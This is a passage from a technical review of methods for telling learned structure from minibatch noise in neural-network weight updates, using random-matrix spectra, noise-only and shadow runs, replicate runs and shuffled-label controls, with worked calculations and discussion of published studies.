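A strong signal can also hide a weaker one in this comparison. Suppose the matrix also contains a signal of strength 30, equal to the norm of the noise. If this signal is spread over many entries, it doubles their variance, so the edge of the shuffled copy rises from 1.90 to 2.68. The weaker outlier at 2.45 then appears to be inside the noise band. Fitting the bulk only to the smaller singular values would avoid this problem.

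One can also estimate the noise level of an accumulated update from the gradients. Chaitanya and colleagues split a minibatch into two equal halves and took half the difference between their gradients. The mean gradient cancels, leaving noise with the same covariance as the noise in the full-minibatch gradient. Under plain SGD, if each gradient entry has noise of standard deviation g, then after D independent steps at learning rate η, the noise in each entry of the accumulated update has standard deviation s = ηg√D. This estimate doesn't use the accumulated update itself, so structure in the update cannot inflate it.

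### Outliers in W and in ΔW

Structure may be visible as an outlier in the accumulated update ΔW much earlier than in the current weights W. ΔW contains only the change over the chosen interval, whereas an outlier in W must stand out against everything else in the matrix, including its random initialization.

Suppose the initial 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has s = 0.03, and noise drift has added changes with s = 0.003. A learned signal of strength 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.95 for W, so it produces no outlier in W. In ΔW, the threshold is 0.095 and the edge is 0.19, so the signal appears at 0.52, almost three times the edge.

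But an outlier in ΔW can come from structure that W already had. If W contains an outlier of strength 10 and weight decay shrinks it by 5%, ΔW contains a component of strength 0.5 along the same directions. The spectrum of ΔW looks the same as in the previous example, although the old structure has weakened and the network has learned nothing. Comparing the singular vectors of ΔW with those of the earlier weights would reveal the overlap.

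Systematic movement can also be mistaken for minibatch noise, because it can give ΔW the spectrum of a random matrix. In the earlier example of weight decay acting alone, ΔW after 1,000 steps is −0.63W₀, where W₀ is the initial matrix. Since W₀ has independent random entries, so does ΔW, and its spectrum fits the Marchenko–Pastur law even though the movement is completely systematic. A good fit to the law therefore does not establish that minibatch noise produced the change.

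### Noise with correlated entries

The usual noise edge assumes independent entries, but the gradients of a neural network don't have them. For one training example, a layer's gradient is the outer product of an error vector δ and the layer's input vector a, so its entry in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ. A minibatch averages B such products. If the errors average to zero and are independent of the inputs,

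covariance of entries (i, j) and (k, l) = E[δᵢδₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ] / B.

Gradient noise is stronger along input directions in which the inputs are larger. Correlated errors likewise make it stronger along some output directions than others.

Let one input direction have ℓ times the variance of the others. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the condition under which such a direction separates from the bulk. In the notation used here, it is ℓ > 1 + √(n/m), with n inputs and m outputs. In a square matrix, a direction with more than twice the variance of the others is enough. The resulting singular value is

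s√[ℓ(m + n/(ℓ − 1))],

where s is the standard deviation along the other directions. For m = n = 1,000, s = 0.03 and ℓ = 50, the outlier is at 6.78, about 3.6 times the naive edge of 1.90. This matrix contains only noise.

The ratio can be much larger than 50. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they share a positive mean. If 1,000 independent signals with a standard normal distribution pass through ReLU, the mean square of the outputs along their common direction is about 468 times that along any other. For an otherwise similar layer with these inputs, the formula gives a noise outlier of 20.5, nearly 11 times the naive edge. Centering the inputs would reduce or remove this outlier.

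A covariance-corrected bulk uses the measured variances. Let τⱼ be the variance along input direction j divided by a common reference variance, and let s be the noise level in a direction with τ = 1. The corrected upper edge satisfies

edge² = ms² · min over h of [1/h + (1/m)Σⱼ τⱼ/(1 − τⱼh)],

where h ranges from 0 to 1 divided by the largest τ. If every τ equals 1, the result is the ordinary edge, s(√m + √n). With one τ of 50, the edge in the example rises to about 7.0, just above the noise outlier at 6.78. When the errors are also correlated, it is simpler to generate a matrix of independent noise, multiply it on each side by the square root of the measured covariance, and compute its singular values.

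Raising the edge in this way would hide a learned signal of strength 2 in one of the ordinary directions. Whitening avoids this by dividing the part of ΔW along each input direction by √τ. The noise then has equal variance in every direction, the edge returns to 1.90, and the signal is again visible at 2.45. A signal along the strong direction becomes about seven times weaker, which is appropriate because the noise there was seven times larger.

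The correction requires averaging the input covariances over the interval that ΔW covers, because they change as earlier layers learn. Adam and Muon also weaken the correction because they reshape the noise after the gradient has been computed. A noise outlier can still line up with a meaningful input direction simply because the inputs vary most along it. If only the inputs are correlated, the output side of the outlier is random and should differ between repeated runs.

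Xu attributed the mismatch with the Marchenko–Pastur law to Adam, but correlated inputs may also contribute, and they could produce such a mismatch under plain SGD too.

### How singular values move under repeated noise

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes a spectrum at one moment. Dyson Brownian motion, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, describes how the spectrum moves as noise accumulates. Suppose that each step adds independent noise of variance v to every entry. The average change in the squared singular value σₖ² is then

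v[m + Σ_{j≠k} (σₖ² + σⱼ²)/(σₖ² − σⱼ²)],

and it also receives a random kick with standard deviation 2σₖ√v.

The term vm raises every squared singular value equally. The sum pushes neighboring values apart, an effect physicists call repulsion, and the push becomes very strong when two values nearly coincide. Two equal singular values stay equal only if several independent random numbers are all zero, so noise almost always splits them. The repulsion terms cancel when added over all the singular values, so the expected squared distance grows by mnv per step, as in a free random walk.

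If ΔW starts at zero and accumulates only independent noise of constant strength, its spectrum keeps the Marchenko–Pastur shape and its edge grows as √t. The gaps between singular values also widen as √t, so a widening gap alone is not evidence of a transition. A singular value that grows in proportion to t must have a systematic cause if the noise meets these conditions.

*Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (Aarts, Lucini and Park, 2024) adds to the noise a pull toward a minimum of the loss. The pull per step is proportional to the learning rate α, while the noise variance per step is proportional to α²/B, where B is the batch size. When the two balance, the spread of the eigenvalues depends only on α/B. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should therefore leave the final distribution unchanged, and the typical gap between neighboring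 eigenvalues should grow as √(α/B).

They tested these predictions on restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer models that learn a probability distribution. Each machine had ten visible and ten hidden units, and the target distribution contained four pairs of equal eigenvalues. They trained 7,500 machines at each combination of learning rate α and batch size B. Repulsion between eigenvalues kept the machines from learning the equal pairs exactly. The gaps between the learned eigenvalues in each pair followed the distribution that random-matrix theory predicts, and their average size grew in proportion to √(α/B).

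The evidence from other networks is weaker. In *Random Matrix Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Park, Favoni and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 2 × 2 weight matrices to copy another network, but had to add noise because training did not produce enough. In the small GPT described above, the overall spectrum had changed substantially after 5,000 steps, but the gaps between eigenvalues still matched random-matrix theory and so gave no sign of learning. Aarts and colleagues did not test the α/B rule in that experiment because it used AdamW, whose adaptive steps complicate the rule.

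In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) combined noise and the loss gradient in an equation for each singular value of a rectangular matrix. They used it to forecast the eight largest singular values of one layer in a CIFAR-10 classifier over 800 batches. The forecasts were close until about batch 300, when a tail of large values began to form. Olsen and colleagues suspect the errors came from noise that was stronger in some directions than others. Since the forecasts also used the gradient, their early accuracy does not show that noise alone explains the spectrum.

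The equation's noise terms also contain an error. Independent noise adds mnv to the expected squared norm at each step, but the printed formula adds only about half of this for a large matrix.

Olsen and colleagues also propose a long-run distribution for the singular values, which they say explains the heavy tails of trained networks. But their formula contains a factor that falls as e^(−cσ²), so large values are much rarer than under a power law. Their derivation leaves out repulsion, and in their comparison the formula substantially underpredicted the number of values in the tail.

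### Correlation traps

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, fit a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to the shuffled copy, and count the copy's eigenvalues that lie well beyond the bulk's edge. They call these outliers "correlation traps". Shuffling removes structure that depends on how the weights are arranged, so a trap must come from the values themselves.

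In one study, a three-layer network was trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps, using AdamW without weight decay. The network fitted its training set, grokked, and reached its best test accuracy around step 1 million. Test accuracy then fell while training accuracy stayed perfect, a phase the paper calls "anti-grokking". A small transformer trained on modular addition went through the same phases. The paper's abstract describes a collapse to chance, but test accuracy was still about 50% on the ten digits and averaged 68% on modular addition.

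The timing of the traps is the best evidence that they indicate overfitting. The digit network had no traps before grokking, when it also had high training accuracy and poor test accuracy, and none at its best test accuracy. By step 10 million, its first layer had an average of 7.5 traps (standard deviation 5.6) and its second layer had one. In the modular addition network, every layer went from zero traps to between three and seven. The digit network's leading input pattern had also come to resemble a specific digit, which suggests that the network had memorized a prototype.

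In a follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), Prakash and Martin found the same order of events in a GPT-2-style transformer that combined facts from an artificial knowledge graph. Traps still appeared only in the last phase when they changed the overall scale of the weights. This rules out weight size as an explanation, but it also follows from the definition, because multiplying a matrix by a constant moves its outliers and its noise edge by the same factor.

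A few extreme weights can create a trap. The February paper proves that an outlier survives shuffling if one entry exceeds the noise edge. It also describes the edge as the strength at which a signal separates from the bulk, but the actual threshold, s(mn)^(1/4), is lower. The digit network's 200 × 784 first layer started with s = 0.165, which gives an edge of 6.95 and a threshold of 3.28. After test accuracy declined, one of its weights was about −14.78. If the other weights had kept their initial spread, that weight alone would produce a singular value of about 15.7.

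The second layer is harder to explain this way. On the same assumption, its threshold is 4.62, and the largest weight mentioned in the paper, about −4.68, would produce a singular value right at the edge. A shared shift in the weights could produce the trap instead. In this 200 × 200 layer, an average shift of more than 0.023, or 7% of the initial standard deviation, would pass the threshold. Prakash and Martin describe traps as accompanied by a large shift in the mean. Shvetsov and colleagues found that such a shift can develop even on random data, so it need not reflect memorization of particular examples.

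To find the cause of a trap, researchers could subtract the mean before shuffling, and then cap the few largest weights. The trap comes from a shared shift if it disappears after the first step, and from extreme weights if it disappears after the second.

Other results are also evidence against treating traps as a measure of overfitting. In *SETOL* (2025), Martin and Christopher Hinrichs observed a trap after multiplying the learning rate by 32, but both training and test accuracy were worse, whereas overfitting normally leaves training accuracy high. In the follow-up on grokking, replacing most traps with random vectors either lowered test accuracy further or changed it little. Prakash and Martin call a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so their label includes traps that help the network.

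Adding weight decay gave mixed evidence. The first layer had two traps instead of 7.5, and test accuracy declined much less. But the second layer had one trap either way, despite the large difference in accuracy. Weight decay also limits extreme weights directly, so it could reduce the number of traps even if they were unrelated to overfitting.

The follow-up also reports many traps in two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Prakash and Martin say these counts do not establish harmful overfitting. For now, a trap is better treated as a reason to inspect a layer's extreme weights and mean than as proof of harmful overfitting.

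Training length could also explain the traps, because they appeared only in the longest-trained checkpoints. With the digit network's learning rate of 0.0005, Adam's η√D formula gives a typical wander of 1.5 per weight between steps 1 million and 10 million, which is nine times the first layer's initial spread. The estimate assumes that gradients stay well above ε and that the loss does not confine the weights, so the real wander may be much smaller. Neither grokking study includes a noise-only run of the same length, which would show whether Adam can create traps without fitting any data.

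## Noise-only runs and repeated runs

A noise-only run needs gradient noise with no mean gradient, and artificial noise may be a poor substitute for real noise. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) passed both kinds through Muon's momentum at one checkpoint. In one attention query matrix, momentum cut the excess in the paper's noise measure by 76% for independent Gaussian noise, 78% for Gaussian noise with a matched covariance, and 55% for real noise. It is therefore safer to take the noise from the network's own gradients and remove their mean.

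### Half the difference between two half-batches

Split each minibatch at random into two equal halves with average gradients g₁ and g₂. The gradient of the whole minibatch is (g₁ + g₂)/2. Let its mean be m and its noise covariance C. Each half has half as many examples, so its noise covariance is 2C. Now take

n = (g₁ − g₂)/2.

Both halves have mean m, so the average of n is (m − m)/2 = 0. If the examples are independent, the covariances of the two halves add, and the factor of one half divides their sum by four:

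Cov(n) = (2C + 2C)/4 = C.

Chaitanya and colleagues prove both results and base their noise estimate on this difference. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) applies the same split at every training step to separate persistent motion from sampling noise in different singular directions.

A noise-only run gives the optimizer the noise n instead of the gradient. In the simplest version, the resulting updates change the network's weights, which may move into regions of higher loss where the gradient noise is different. A "shadow run" avoids this by training the real network normally while a second copy of the optimizer receives n at each step. This second optimizer adds its updates to a separate displacement that never affects the network. All the noise is therefore sampled along the real training path, and the method needs no extra training examples.

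The average displacement of a shadow run is exactly zero, even under Adam or Muon, if its momentum starts at zero. Swapping the two halves at every step leaves g₁ + g₂ and therefore the real run unchanged, but it flips the sign of every n, which reverses the shadow displacement. Because the split is random, the two versions are equally likely. Several shadow copies with different random signs can therefore give a range of null results from one real run.

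The main weakness of a noise-only run is that removing the mean gradient removes more than learning. It also removes the pull that returns a weight to the minimum after noise has displaced it, so the weight drifts freely. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, estimated the noisiest direction of AdamW's updates in a language model. At their smallest batch size, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as strongly along that direction as along an average random one. A noise-only run would greatly overstate noise drift in such directions.

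Half-batch differences also lose the cancellation within each epoch that Kühn and Rosenow described. Batch normalization complicates them further, because half a minibatch has different statistics from the whole. If the real run uses gradient clipping, which shortens unusually long gradients, n should be scaled by the whole minibatch's clipping factor. Chaitanya and colleagues do this in their noise estimate but note that it generally introduces some bias.

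### Labels from the network's own predictions

The second construction works for classifiers and language models with cross-entropy loss. The network turns its output scores into probabilities p, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Now replace the real label with one drawn at random from p. The average of y is then p, so

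average of (p − y) = p − p = 0.

The gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀ(p − y), where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to the weights. J does not depend on the label, so the expected weight gradient is also zero for each input separately. In a language model, the input text stays real, and only the target token at each position comes from the model's predictions. The program must draw new labels from the current predictions at every step, because the network could memorize a fixed set.

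This construction changes the noise covariance, which for one example becomes Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, the Fisher information matrix. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) derives the same result for labels sampled from a teacher model. Real labels give a different matrix, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains that the similarity between the two matrices depends on how well the model matches the distribution that produced the data.

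The mismatch is severe in a network that has memorized its training set. If a two-class network assigns probability p to the correct label, the squared error signal is (1 − p)² with the real label and averages p(1 − p) with a sampled one.

| Probability of the correct label | Real label | Sampled label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
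| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

Networks in grokking experiments spend much of their training in this state, so sampled labels would make their gradient noise far too strong. If the excess were uniform, Adam's rescaling would remove much of it, but it varies between examples, so it also changes the directions of the noise. Sampled labels are better suited to language-model pretraining, where most of the text is new to the model.

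A variant draws the labels from a frozen copy of the checkpoint, whose predictions are p₀. The expected gradient is zero at the start. Once the weights move, it becomes Jᵀ(p − p₀), which pulls the predictions back toward p₀. This restores the loss's upward curvature in the directions that affect the outputs, so the variant may be a better null model for a network that has settled.

### What must match the real run

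A noise-only run should start from the same checkpoint as the real run and use the same batch size, learning-rate schedule, clipping and number of steps. *Refresh or Realize?* (2026) uses strict matching of this kind for a different comparison. Both runs in a pair restore the full training state, including the optimizer's running averages, and set the random seeds at every step, so they differ only in the setting under study.

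In a noise-only run, Adam's running average of past gradients should start at zero. Otherwise, the mean gradient it carries over from earlier training would keep pushing the weights, by the equivalent of nine more steps at β₁ = 0.9. But the running average of squared gradients should carry over, because it sets the scale of each update. Copying it from the real run at every step also keeps Adam from rescaling the noise differently once the mean is gone.

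Muon has no such scale to copy, and its steps keep their full length even when the mean gradient is removed, so a noise-only run under Muon does not measure how much of the real path was noise. The repeated runs described below measure this better.

Weight decay continues in both constructions because it does not come from the loss. For the earlier 768 × 768 matrix, with an initial norm of 15.4, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, decay alone moves the weights by about 0.5 in 1,000 steps and 4.0 in 10,000. In the real run, the loss gradient can oppose this shrinkage where it would raise the loss. Nothing opposes it in a noise-only run, so researchers should run the null both with and without decay. In a shadow run, decay should shrink only the accumulated noise.

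### Random rewards: zero mean, changed behavior

Reinforcement learning with random scores comes close to a noise-only run in practice. Normally, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the grader with fair coin flips that score each response zero or one. For fixed responses, swapping all the zeros and ones gives an equally likely set of scores and reverses the gradient, so the expected raw gradient is zero. The noise remains, because with eight responses per prompt the average squared score after normalization is 1 − 2⁻⁷, or 0.992.

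Actual training doesn't meet all the assumptions of this proof. Nucleus sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens, changes the distribution of responses, and AdamW transforms the gradient. Clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, can create a nonzero mean gradient. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives that when rewards are wrong half the time, the expected gradient is zero while a token's probability is within the clipping limits, but can push the probability back toward those limits when it is outside them.

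Noise-only training can change a model's behavior substantially. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews reports that Qwen-Math models improved strikingly on the MATH500 mathematics test after training with random rewards. One explanation is that the models had already encountered the test problems and training reinforced memorized solutions. Another is that clipping favored tokens that were already likely.

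Noise can change a network's behavior even when the mean gradient is exactly zero. If a quantity f depends on a weight w and noise gives w a variance V, the average of f changes by about ½f″(w)V. A network at a minimum of its loss will therefore get worse on average, so a change in performance during a noise-only run does not prove that some mean gradient remained.

None of the studies cited here used a noise-only run to test a claimed stage of learning. The shadow run and the use of self-sampled labels as a null for weight movement follow from the derivations above, but they still need testing on real transitions.

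### Replicate runs

Replicate runs start from one checkpoint and differ only in the order or choice of minibatches. They keep the real gradient, including its restoring pull and its interaction with the optimizer. Let S be the average displacement over all the minibatch sequences that could have occurred. Two replicates then have displacements

Δ₁ = S + N₁ and Δ₂ = S + N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ average to zero by definition. If the two sequences are independent, every term in the inner product except S · S averages to zero:

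E[Δ₁ · Δ₂] = ‖S‖².

Suppose both displacements have length 30 and the cosine between them is 0.3. Their inner product is 30 × 30 × 0.3 = 270, so the shared part has length √270, or about 16.4. The noise part has squared length 900 − 270 = 630, so its length is about 25.1. When the displacements have equal lengths, the cosine equals the systematic share of the squared distance, which is 30% here.

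The average of the two displacements would have length 24.2 instead of 16.4, because averaging removes only half the noise variance. The inner product avoids this bias, but it can be imprecise. If the noise spreads evenly over 100 directions and the shared part lies within them, the estimate of 270 has a standard deviation of about 86. With a million directions, the standard deviation is about 0.9. More runs improve the precision, since four runs give six pairs to average.

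*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes a related single-step method, which estimates the squared mean gradient by comparing gradients at two batch sizes. Belilovsky and colleagues used longer runs, restarting a language model with 178 million weights 64 times from the same weights and optimizer state and varying only the data. They then split each displacement into its mean and noise. After 30 steps, the noise was as concentrated as if it had spread evenly over about one in 120 of the available directions for AdamW, and about one in 12 for Muon. They were studying how to combine training across data centers, not looking for stages of learning.

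The shared part includes weight decay and rescaling as well as learned structure. It can also include memorization, because replicates that reshuffle the same training set see the same examples in each epoch. Giving each replicate a separate sample of data would move memorization of particular examples into the noise part.

The order of examples can also affect the noise estimate. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) predicts that the difference between runs trained in two different orders grows in proportion to training time if each run repeats its order, but more slowly if each run reshuffles. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, gives an extreme example from modular arithmetic. Two networks that repeated a fixed order reached 99.5% test accuracy by epochs 487 and 659, while one that reshuffled the same data had reached only 0.30%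 after 5,000 epochs. If each replicate repeated its own fixed order, the estimator could count this order-dependent learning as noise.

### Replicates that reach different solutions

The estimator also understates learning when chance determines which solution a network reaches. Suppose there are K equally good solutions, each requiring a learned displacement of length 20 perpendicular to the others. Two replicates reach the same solution with probability 1/K, so the average inner product of their displacements is 400/K, even though each network's learned displacement has a squared length of 400. With K = 10, the estimator attributes 90% of the learning to noise.

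Real networks often reach different solutions. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained copies of image classifiers from the same starting weights with different data orders and random image changes, then measured the error along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. For all but the smallest network, the error along this line rose to the level of guessing when the copies separated at initialization. This barrier disappeared when ResNet-20 copies shared the first 3% of training on CIFAR-10, or when ResNet-50 copies shared the first 20% on ImageNet.

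The copies could still be far apart even with no barrier between them. Two ResNet-20 copies that split at step 2,000 of 63,000 ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travels over all of training. The distance between two replicates is typically √2 times the length of the noise part, so the noise part was more than 35% of the distance traveled in training.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) showed that replicates can separate without any difference in minibatches. In the experiments, two copies of a network, one with slightly changed weights, were trained on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at initialization produced a barrier between the copies. The same perturbations had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers,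 so the copies probably differed in more than the arrangement of their units.

Differences between replicates started early in training depend on both the amount of minibatch noise and how strongly training amplifies small disturbances. Starting replicates later and comparing them over short intervals reduces this problem. However, training doesn't always become more stable with time. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining made some language models more sensitive during fine-tuning.

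Comparing networks' outputs can reveal shared learning that comparing their weights would miss. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compared 18 pairs of fine-tuning runs of image-and-text models. The cosine between their weight updates was 0.14 to 0.24, but the cosine between the changes in how strongly they matched images to text prompts was 0.93 to 0.97. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), the cosine between weight updates was 0.026, while the changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934.

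Much of the second gap comes from the method of fine-tuning. Each update was a product BA. The random matrix A differed between seeds and changed little during training, so the updates would have been nearly perpendicular whatever the networks learned. A proper replicate would keep the same initial A. Researchers can also apply the inner-product estimator to changes in outputs on held-out inputs. Litman and Guo show that the mean gradient's effect on test outputs also grows linearly, while the effect of the noise shows square-root growth.

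### Training with less noise

Full-batch training removes minibatch noise but not the randomness from image augmentation or dropout. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way with random augmentation reached 95.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching a highly tuned SGD baseline. Training without any randomness also matched tuned SGD when neither used augmentation. Full-batch training took far longer to run, so it is practical mainly for small networks.

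Under Adam, removing the noise also changes the speed of systematic motion. Suppose a weight's gradient noise is 100 times its mean gradient. With minibatches, Adam divides the gradient by roughly the size of the noise, so the mean gradient moves the weight by 0.01η per step. After 1,000 steps, the systematic displacement is 10η and the typical noise displacement is 32η. Without noise, Adam divides by the size of the mean gradient, and the weight moves 1,000η in the same number of steps. Keeping the squared-gradient averages from the minibatch run would avoid this hundredfold speedup.

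Full-batch training can also remove motion that is not a random walk. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) describes networks with a surface of zero-loss solutions. Gradient descent stops when it reaches this surface, but noise may keep it moving along the surface. If late movement disappears in the full-batch run, it depended on noise, but it may still have had a direction, because noise can favor certain solutions.

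Researchers can also increase the noise and measure how the distance changes. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, combined the gradients of two independent minibatches as αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂. Because the coefficients sum to 1, the mean gradient stays the same, while the noise variance is multiplied by α² + (1 − α)², which is 5 when α = 2. In the replicate example, the expected squared distance would rise from 900 to 270 + 5 × 630 = 3,420, and the noise part could be calculated from the increase.

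That calculation requires plain SGD and a mean path that does not depend on the noise. Mori and Ueda used Adam, and the extra noise changed their results, for example raising the best test accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 88.05% to 88.77%. They were trying to improve accuracy rather than measure noise drift.

Lowering the learning rate η takes much less compute than full-batch training, but it removes only part of the noise. Near a minimum, plain SGD with gradient noise of standard deviation s settles at a variance of about ηs²/(2h) along a direction with curvature h. Cutting η tenfold reduces this variance tenfold, but the weights take ten times as many steps to settle. Lowering η doesn't remove the noise already accumulated along flat directions.

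*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss surface to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides while moving along the river. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing and reveals the progress already made. If the loss falls suddenly when the learning rate drops, the fall may therefore come from the weights settling rather than from new learning.

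A lower learning rate also slows progress along the river, and in AdamW it weakens the weight decay applied at each step. To compare two checkpoints, researchers could train a copy of each through the same short learning-rate decay and measure the difference between the results. This would remove much of the bouncing from both, but the difference would still include noise drift along the river. None of the studies above used this comparison or the replicate estimator to test a claimed stage of learning.

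## Shuffled-label controls

Shuffling the labels changes training less than a noise-only run does, which removes the mean gradient. The network still trains on an ordinary loss, but nothing it learns about the labels can help with new examples. If a statistic of the weights changes in the same way with real and shuffled labels, the change is not evidence of learning that generalizes.

### What shuffling keeps and removes

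The control permutes the training labels across the examples, which removes the link between inputs and labels. The inputs and the number of examples in each class stay the same, and the architecture, initialization, optimizer and number of steps can too. Some researchers draw each label at random instead, which preserves the class counts only on average. Either way, with ten equal classes, about 10% of the examples keep their correct label by chance.

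In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues adapted this control from the randomization tests of classical statistics. They trained standard image classifiers on random labels without retuning anything. On CIFAR-10, an Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with both real and random labels, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with real labels and 9.78% with random ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor.

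*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compares how networks learn from real and random labels. It reports that networks trained on real data learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones.

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) permuted a fraction of the labels, often half, and trained several image classifiers from ten seeds. Before the networks fitted the wrong labels, they assigned many of the mislabeled images to their true class. Memorization came late and mostly in the last layers, while the features in the early layers barely changed. Returning later layers to their weights from an earlier epoch restored generalization. A statistic averaged over the whole network can therefore hide the difference that the control should reveal.

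### Fixed and refreshed labels

If the permutation stays fixed for the whole run, the network can memorize it, and the mean gradient points toward doing so. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved this exactly for a linear network trained by full-batch gradient descent. Let λ be the strength of the inputs along one of their principal components, and z the network's weight along it. With purely random labels and a start at zero, their solution becomes

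z(t) = (ε/√λ)(1 − e^(−λt/τ)),

where ε is a random number set by the labels and τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Early in training, z grows in proportion to time, so the diffusion exponent is 2. There is no minibatch noise in this model and no rule to learn, yet the motion is perfectly steady.

In this solution, a weight fitted to random labels along a component with λ = 1 approaches a typical size of σ, the standard deviation of ε, in a time of about τ. With λ = 0.01, it approaches 10σ but takes about 100τ. Fitting random labels therefore produces large, slow movement late in training, along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. When the data also contain a real rule, the weight approaches the rule's value plus ε/√λ, and both parts grow at the same rate, so the time course along one component cannot separate learning from memorization in this model.

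Refreshed labels remove the fixed target. Averaged over all permutations, the label of every example is q, the vector of class frequencies. The expected gradient is then

Jᵀ(p − q),

with p and J as defined for self-sampled labels. The gradient pulls every prediction toward the class frequencies, so a refreshed run starts with some systematic motion. Once p = q for every input, the expected gradient is zero, and the run becomes equivalent to one that samples labels from the network's own predictions.

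In a trained network, p is far from q, so with refreshed labels this pull would first erase what the network had learned. Fixed shuffled labels would also contradict the network's predictions. Both controls therefore suit runs that start from initialization, and neither can model noise drift after a trained checkpoint.

### Three kinds of labels from the same start

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared networks trained on correct labels, labels shuffled once, and labels reshuffled every epoch. For each of five seeds, three copies of a network started from the same weights and saw the same images in the same order. The network had five hidden ReLU layers and about 1.5 million weights. It trained for 100 epochs with AdamW on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes.

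| After 100 epochs, mean of five seeds | Correct | Fixed shuffled | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy on assigned labels | 99.5% | 67.9% | 10.0% |
| Test accuracy | 89.4% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Norm of all the weights | 128.7 | 135.9 | 34.2 |
| Distance moved in the last epoch | 10.4 | 8.0 | 0.08 |
| Effective rank of 128 neurons in the third hidden layer | 107.6 | 113.2 | 117.8 |

The networks with fixed shuffled labels learned nothing useful about clothing, yet they ended with the largest weights.

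Their movement was also persistent. If each epoch's displacement were perpendicular to the current weights, the squared norm would grow by the squared displacement, as in a free random walk. Interpolating between the epochs that Gogulapati reports gives the ratio of actual growth to this prediction. For fixed shuffled labels, the ratio was about 1 between epochs 1 and 10, when accuracy on the assigned labels was still at chance, and about 2.2 between epochs 10 and 100, as the networks memorized them. For correct labels, it was about 2.0 in the first interval and 1.4 in the second. Late in training, memorization moved the weights outward more consistently than learning the real task did, although part of that outward movement may be rescaling.

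In the first epoch, the refreshed and fixed shuffled runs moved similar distances (9.4 and 9.2), as expected when no example has yet appeared twice. By epoch 50 the runs differed, and the refreshed networks were moving only 0.09 per epoch. Weight decay explains most of this movement. At Gogulapati's settings, it shrinks the weights by 0.2% per epoch, which is 0.07 for a norm of 34.2.

The rest of the movement probably stopped because every ReLU neuron in the last hidden layer had become inactive, so the output no longer depended on the image. If a network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, a batch of 256 random labels produces a gradient on the ten output biases with a typical length of √(0.9/256), or 0.059. Gogulapati measured 0.057 for the entire network, which leaves almost nothing for the other weights. The negative weight shift that Shvetsov and colleagues found on random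 data could have made these neurons inactive.

Using the last epochs of these runs as a baseline would make noise drift look negligible, but only because the noise had stopped reaching the weights. Between epochs 5 and 10, the refreshed networks still moved about 6 per epoch, compared with a little over 9 for correct labels. Adam's η√D formula predicts about 18 per epoch if every weight receives independent noise. Noise alone could therefore move the weights at least as far as training on correct labels did.

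The labels do not need to change every epoch. With fixed shuffled labels, training accuracy was only 10.2% after ten epochs, so reshuffling every ten epochs would have prevented almost all memorization in this setup. A network that memorizes faster would need more frequent reshuffling.

### What networks learn from the inputs alone

Shuffling labels leaves the inputs intact, and networks can learn their structure without useful labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that for centered Gaussian inputs, the first-layer weight covariance acquires the same principal components as the input covariance.

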